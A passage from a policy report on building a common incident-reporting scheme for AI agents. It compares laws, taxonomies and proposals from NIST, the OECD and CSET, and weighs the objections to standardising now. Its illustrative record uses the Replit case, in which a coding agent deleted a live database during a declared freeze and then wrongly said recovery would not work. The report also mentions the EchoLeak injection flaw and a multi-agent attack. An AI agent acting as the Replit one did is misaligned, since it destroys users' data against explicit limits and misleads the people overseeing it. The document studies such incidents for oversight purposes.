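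The fourth doesn't require any harm, whereas the EU's definition of a serious incident does. A developer might therefore have to report the same deception in California but not in Europe. Legislators can remove such differences, as New York did when it replaced the thresholds in an earlier version of its RAISE Act (100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage) with California's definition. Sidhu and colleagues point out that none of these laws defines the general term "incident". Legislators could therefore keep their current reporting triggers and still accept a common record for less serious events.

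Finally, no organisation has both the authority to require reports and the data to check them. California and the EU can require reports only of events that meet their legal definitions. NIST and the NSA accept reports of control incidents but can't require them. Developers have many of the logs, and public incident databases mostly have news stories. In September 2026 Senator Edward Markey proposed a five-member federal board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. The board wouldn't be a regulator, and the bill has only been introduced.

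CVE numbers spread even though MITRE couldn't order software companies to use them, so a common scheme doesn't always need legal authority behind it. But outsiders can often study software and describe its flaws without the maker's help, whereas they usually can't reconstruct what an agent did on somebody else's platform. Access to data is therefore probably the larger obstacle, and legal authority matters mainly as a way to get it.

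The division between specialists best explains why the categories differ, while scattered records and fear of liability better explain why reports contain so little. A common vocabulary would make the categories consistent, but it would not make the reports more detailed.

### Whether agreement is possible

The argument that developers, customers and authorities could agree on a shared record has three premises:

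1. Some facts about an agent's failure can be observed on every platform.
2. Different people can label those facts consistently.
3. The parties who have the facts have a reason to supply them.

The first premise is true of many actions. An agent acts through tools, so when it deletes a file or sends a message, at least two systems could record the action: the software that runs the agent and the system that receives the command. The receiving system's record is particularly useful because the agent doesn't write it.

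The receiving system may still fail to identify the agent. If an agent uses its owner's account, the log may show only that the owner deleted a database. The Mitiga executive criticises the US guidance because it recommends monitoring the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. The same article recommends giving each agent its own credentials, which would make the first premise true on more platforms.

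Permissions are harder to describe than actions, and harm is often even harder to observe. Eurasia Review points out that an account may have permission to use a tool even though the task doesn't authorise every use of it. For example, an agent asked to compare offers may be technically able to place an order. A report therefore has to include both what the agent could do and what it was asked to do.

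The second premise is plausible but untested for the facts that matter most. Agreement on severity was low in MIT's pilot, but severity is a matter of judgement, and reviewers should find it easier to agree on whether an agent deleted something. Even simple questions need rules, though. In the Replit case, Lemkin was the user, but the deleted database described executives who had nothing to do with his project. Reviewers might disagree on whether those executives count as affected outsiders. A rule could say that an outsider counts only if the agent used, changed or exposed that person's own accounts or systems, or exposed information about them.

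A good test would be to give the same 50 incident files to reviewers at several companies, have them fill in each field independently, and publish how closely they agreed on each one. The organisers could then rewrite or remove the fields with poor agreement before anyone made them mandatory.

The third premise is the weakest. Affected companies have a reason to share information, because someone else may be able to identify the source of an attack. Customers have reason to want reports from their suppliers, and participants in NIST's workshop suggested that contracts include incident notices, audit rights and commitments to provide evidence. A developer has less to gain from voluntarily reporting its own failures. It may follow the US guidance anyway if courts start to treat it as a standard of reasonable care, which the lawyers writing in National Law Review consider likely.

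The recipient can also make reporting more worthwhile. SC Media's *One report, many missions*, an opinion article about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, argues that a company should be able to report once to CISA and have the government pass the report to other agencies. The information would keep its legal protections when shared, and CISA would send back useful information, such as a warning that other companies had seen related activity. This seems a better incentive than general appeals to transparency, but it requires an agency with enough staff to analyse the reports.

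All three premises best support a short list of facts about actions and effects. They do little to justify a shared taxonomy of causes, because causes are harder to observe, reviewers disagree about them more, and developers have more reason to withhold them.

### Three designs

| | One full taxonomy | A crosswalk between existing schemes | A common core with extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the parties must agree on | Every category and its boundaries | Which categories correspond | A short list of facts |
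| What readers could compare | Everything, if reviewers apply it consistently | Only distinctions that exist in both schemes | Basic facts everywhere, and details where reports use the same extension |
| What happens when a new kind of failure appears | Everyone revises the taxonomy | Someone revises each affected table | Specialists add or change an extension |

A full taxonomy would be the most useful option if it worked, but safety and security specialists would first have to settle their disagreements, and any later revision would disrupt the classification of old records.

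A crosswalk avoids that negotiation because everybody keeps their own scheme, but it takes a lot of work. Ten schemes form 45 pairs, and each pair needs its own translation table. If one scheme changes, someone has to check nine tables. Translating all ten schemes into one common core would take only ten tables. Crosswalks also can't recover facts that the original record left out.

A common core would contain only what every report needs. Extensions would cover particular kinds of case:

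- A security extension could record a CVE number and the source of any malicious instructions, as in EchoLeak.
- A multi-agent extension could record how many agents took part and how they communicated, as in the Hugging Face attack.
- A test extension could record which safeguards were off and what the test was supposed to elicit, as in AISI's evaluations.

Severity ratings would be recorded separately from the facts, so a reviewer could change a rating without rewriting the record. Harm and loss of control would each have a rating, listed with the name of the scale used.

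CSET's 2024 paper *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* similarly recommended a standard set of information plus adjustments for different fields, such as extra privacy rules. A central authority would set the minimum requirements, and other agencies and organisations would adapt them.

The main weakness of a common core is that it may contain too little information. Sidhu and colleagues note that people disagree about whether a report should contain enough to explain an incident or only enough to show which incidents need investigation. A short core can show which incidents need investigation but can rarely explain them. Companies may also ignore the extensions if they are optional. One solution is to require the core from everyone who has to report, and the extensions only from those who have the relevant logs.

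I think the common core is the best of the three designs, mainly because it would still be useful if the specialists never agreed on causes. The OECD could add the missing fields to its existing format as an extension for agents, so the core wouldn't require a new international form.

### An illustrative core record

The form below is an illustration, not an official proposal. Several fields follow the list in Eurasia Review, which includes the agent's assignment and tools, what it did beyond the assignment, the evidence, and the conditions under which work resumed. The entries for the Replit case come from public accounts, so Replit could probably fill in some of the unknowns from its own logs.

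| Field | Entry for the Replit case |
|---|---|
| 1. Record number and related records | Illustration only; AI Incident Database, Incident 1152 |
| 2. Reporter and sources available | Outside reviewer; public accounts, no logs |
| 3. Dates of the event, its discovery and the end of its effects | Event: July 2025. Discovery: afterwards, by the user. End: when the user recovered the data, exact time unknown |
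| 4. Setting (test, internal use or live use) | Live use, by a customer trying out the product |
| 5. Agent, platform, model and version | Replit's coding agent on Replit; model and version unknown |
| 6. Assignment and stated limits | Software development; no changes to the live system during a freeze |
| 7. Relevant tools and permissions | Could delete the live database; full list unknown |
| 8. Actions in order | The user declared a freeze; the agent deleted the database; the agent's output wrongly stated that restoring the earlier version wouldn't work |
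| 9. Source of the instruction for the harmful action (operator, user, outsider, none found or unknown) | None found |
| 10. Who or what the action affected | SaaStr's database, with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies; no outside system known |
| 11. Harm (occurred, possible only or unknown) | Occurred: loss of business data |
| 12. Recovery (full, partial, none or unknown) | User reported a successful recovery; completeness unknown |
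| 13. Detection and safeguards | User found the deletion; no safeguard prevented it |
| 14. Evidence, and any explanation by the agent | Statements by the user and Replit's chief executive; agent's explanation kept separately and not used as evidence of cause |
| 15. Changes made, and how anyone checked them | Replit announced separate databases, better restoration tools and a planning mode; checks unknown |
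| **Separate ratings** | **Harm: Minor (older CSET scale). Loss of control: Low (illustrative scale)** |

A security team could search such records for every case in which an agent had access to live data and broke an explicit prohibition, whatever the developer called the event. The team could then check its own agents for the same combination. The record doesn't include a judgment on whether the main cause was the model, the permissions or the missing safeguard. Reviewers could disagree about that and still agree on all 15 entries.

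Field 15 includes checks because a company can announce a change that doesn't work. Eurasia Review argues that a clean restart doesn't prove the original problem is gone. The US agencies recommend, for example, replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it.

Different parties could also fill in the record at different times. On July 16, Hugging Face could have described the affected systems and known effects and marked the agents' assignment and permissions "unknown". OpenAI could have added those facts under the same record number once it identified the agents as its own. In its slides from NIST's workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum warned against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. Filling in the record in stages would partly address this concern, because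 a company could name the affected system on the first day and explain the cause a month later.

EchoLeak's CVE entry would be enough unless someone used the flaw to steal a company's data. The attack would then get a core record, with the CVE number in the security extension.

### Who is working on a common scheme

NIST is the most active US government body on this subject, but most of its work is still in the planning stage. On November 2, 2026, it published Internal Report 8621 about its May workshop, which more than 400 people attended. Participants recommended common formats for incident reports and consistent terms for classifying incidents, but NIST hasn't committed to a particular form.

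NIST is considering changes to its guide on information sharing, in addition to its plans for the guides on incident response (SP 800-61) and log management. It also plans a community of interest where companies, researchers, standards organisations and others could identify gaps and try out guidance in exercises. A narrower body, Task Group 8, deals with agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment. MeriTalk says NIST still plans to convene the group, but ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported in October that members had already commented on that month's guidance. So the group seems to exist, though its main discussions may not have started.

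In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that organisations establish severity scoring for control incidents and near misses. The agencies have yet to supply a scale, so companies that follow the advice now will have to design their own, and their scores may not be comparable. NIST could reduce this problem by asking companies to publish their criteria and keep the facts behind each score.

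**The OECD** has made the most progress on a finished international scheme. It has a definition, a public monitor and a reporting format that it intends as a global benchmark. Its scheme lacks detail about agents, and it has no power to make companies use the format. Filling these gaps is much easier than creating a new format, which is a good reason to extend the OECD's work rather than compete with it.

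**ISO and IEC**, which write international technical standards, published ISO/IEC 27035-1, a standard on managing information security incidents, in 2023. Raunak and Cihon also list ISO/IEC 25870 among existing resources for AI incident response, but their slides don't describe its contents or status. Neither reference shows that the two organisations have agreed on categories for agent failures.

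**CSET** has a detailed proposal but no authority to carry it out. It combines three ways of reporting under one standard:

- Mandatory: organisations must report certain incidents, usually to a government agency.
- Voluntary: individuals and groups may report other incidents, usually to an agency or professional body.
- Citizen: members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups report what they find.

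Each way of reporting covers some of the gaps in the others. Mandatory reports can provide first-hand information, but only about events the law covers. Voluntary reports can include near misses, but CSET found that relying on them in healthcare left incidents out and produced data that couldn't be compared. Members of the public can report harm that a company hasn't noticed, but they rarely have the logs. In the Hugging Face case, the developer, the affected company and outside researchers each contributed different facts.

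Markey's proposed board would do some of the work of the independent investigation agency CSET wants. When CSET wrote its proposal, it found no significant US legislative effort to create an AI incident reporting framework. California and New York have since passed reporting laws for the most advanced models, but these laws don't provide the combined system CSET wanted.

*Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) suggests two additions. One is a reporting channel for engineers that removes identifying details, as NASA's does for pilots. The other is a database that registers AI systems before anything goes wrong. An incident report could then link to an entry that already named the system's purpose and the people responsible for it. An agent's entry would need a version history, because the agent's tools and permissions may change after registration.

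The Frontier Model Forum runs a separate exchange, outside mandatory incident reporting, where its members share information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. None of these subjects clearly includes an agent that deletes a customer's database by mistake. The exchange might help developers warn one another about a flaw like EchoLeak, but it is a poor substitute for a common incident record.

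### Objections to standardising now

It may be too early to standardize a full taxonomy, because the standard could fix the wrong categories. Microsoft added seven failure modes to its taxonomy about a year after the first version, and a list of causes written in 2022 might have concentrated on wrong answers from chatbots. This concern applies less to a core record, because most of its fields describe what happened, and later reviewers can reclassify those facts when the categories improve. Those facts have to be recorded at the time, since reviewers can't recover details such as the agent's permissions if nobody wrote them down.

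Waiting also has a drawback, because companies will design their own severity scores in the meantime and contracts may adopt untested definitions. The objection is still partly right, since choosing which facts to record requires guessing what will matter. A sensible compromise would be to publish the core as a trial version, test it on several platforms, and set a date for reviewing the fields.

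A second objection is that reporting incidents puts a company at a disadvantage to those that stay silent. If one developer reports ten incidents and its competitor reports none, journalists and customers may conclude that the first has worse agents. Punishing companies for hiding incidents would help, but only if they are likely to be caught.

Suppose an incident would cost a developer an amount D in lost business and legal claims if it became public. If the developer hides the incident, there is a probability p that outsiders discover it, and the developer then pays an additional penalty P. Reporting is cheaper on average when:

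D < p × (D + P), or P > D × (1 − p) ÷ p

If D is $1 million and outsiders would discover one in ten hidden incidents, the penalty has to exceed $9 million. If they would discover half, it only has to exceed $1 million. This simple model leaves out honesty, the benefits of sharing and the cost of preparing a report, but it shows why reports from victims and the public matter even if they contain little technical detail, because they make hiding an incident riskier.

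Legal protection can reduce D instead. A confidential channel would let a developer share a near miss without immediate bad publicity, as long as the recipient does not disclose it. The Frontier Model Forum warns against information-sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger reporting duties. That concern is reasonable for minor events and early suspicions, but it would be a bad reason to exempt a serious incident that a company would otherwise have to report. Authorities should also avoid ranking developers by their number of reports.

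The third objection is that only large laboratories could afford to comply. Eurasia Review raises this problem and suggests common templates, shared testing facilities and narrow disclosure rules. A small company that builds an agent on someone else's platform may not even have the model's version number, let alone a full record of the agent's steps. Holding the company responsible for every field would punish it for not reporting information it never had.

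Duties could instead depend on what each party can know. The small company would describe the assignment and the effects on its customers, and the platform would supply the version, permissions and sequence of actions. The platform could fill in some of these fields automatically from its logs. In 2024, CSET recommended exploring automated collection, which would also save large companies work.

This wouldn't pay for an independent investigation or for storing logs where agents can't alter them. Small developers would still need help with serious cases, perhaps from a public investigation board. Small developers also need to help design the form. NIST intends Task Group 8 for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks, so its members may propose fields that suit large laboratories and almost no one else. NIST's planned community of interest is meant to be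 broader, so it would be a good place to test whether a five-person software company can complete the core record without hiring a consultant.
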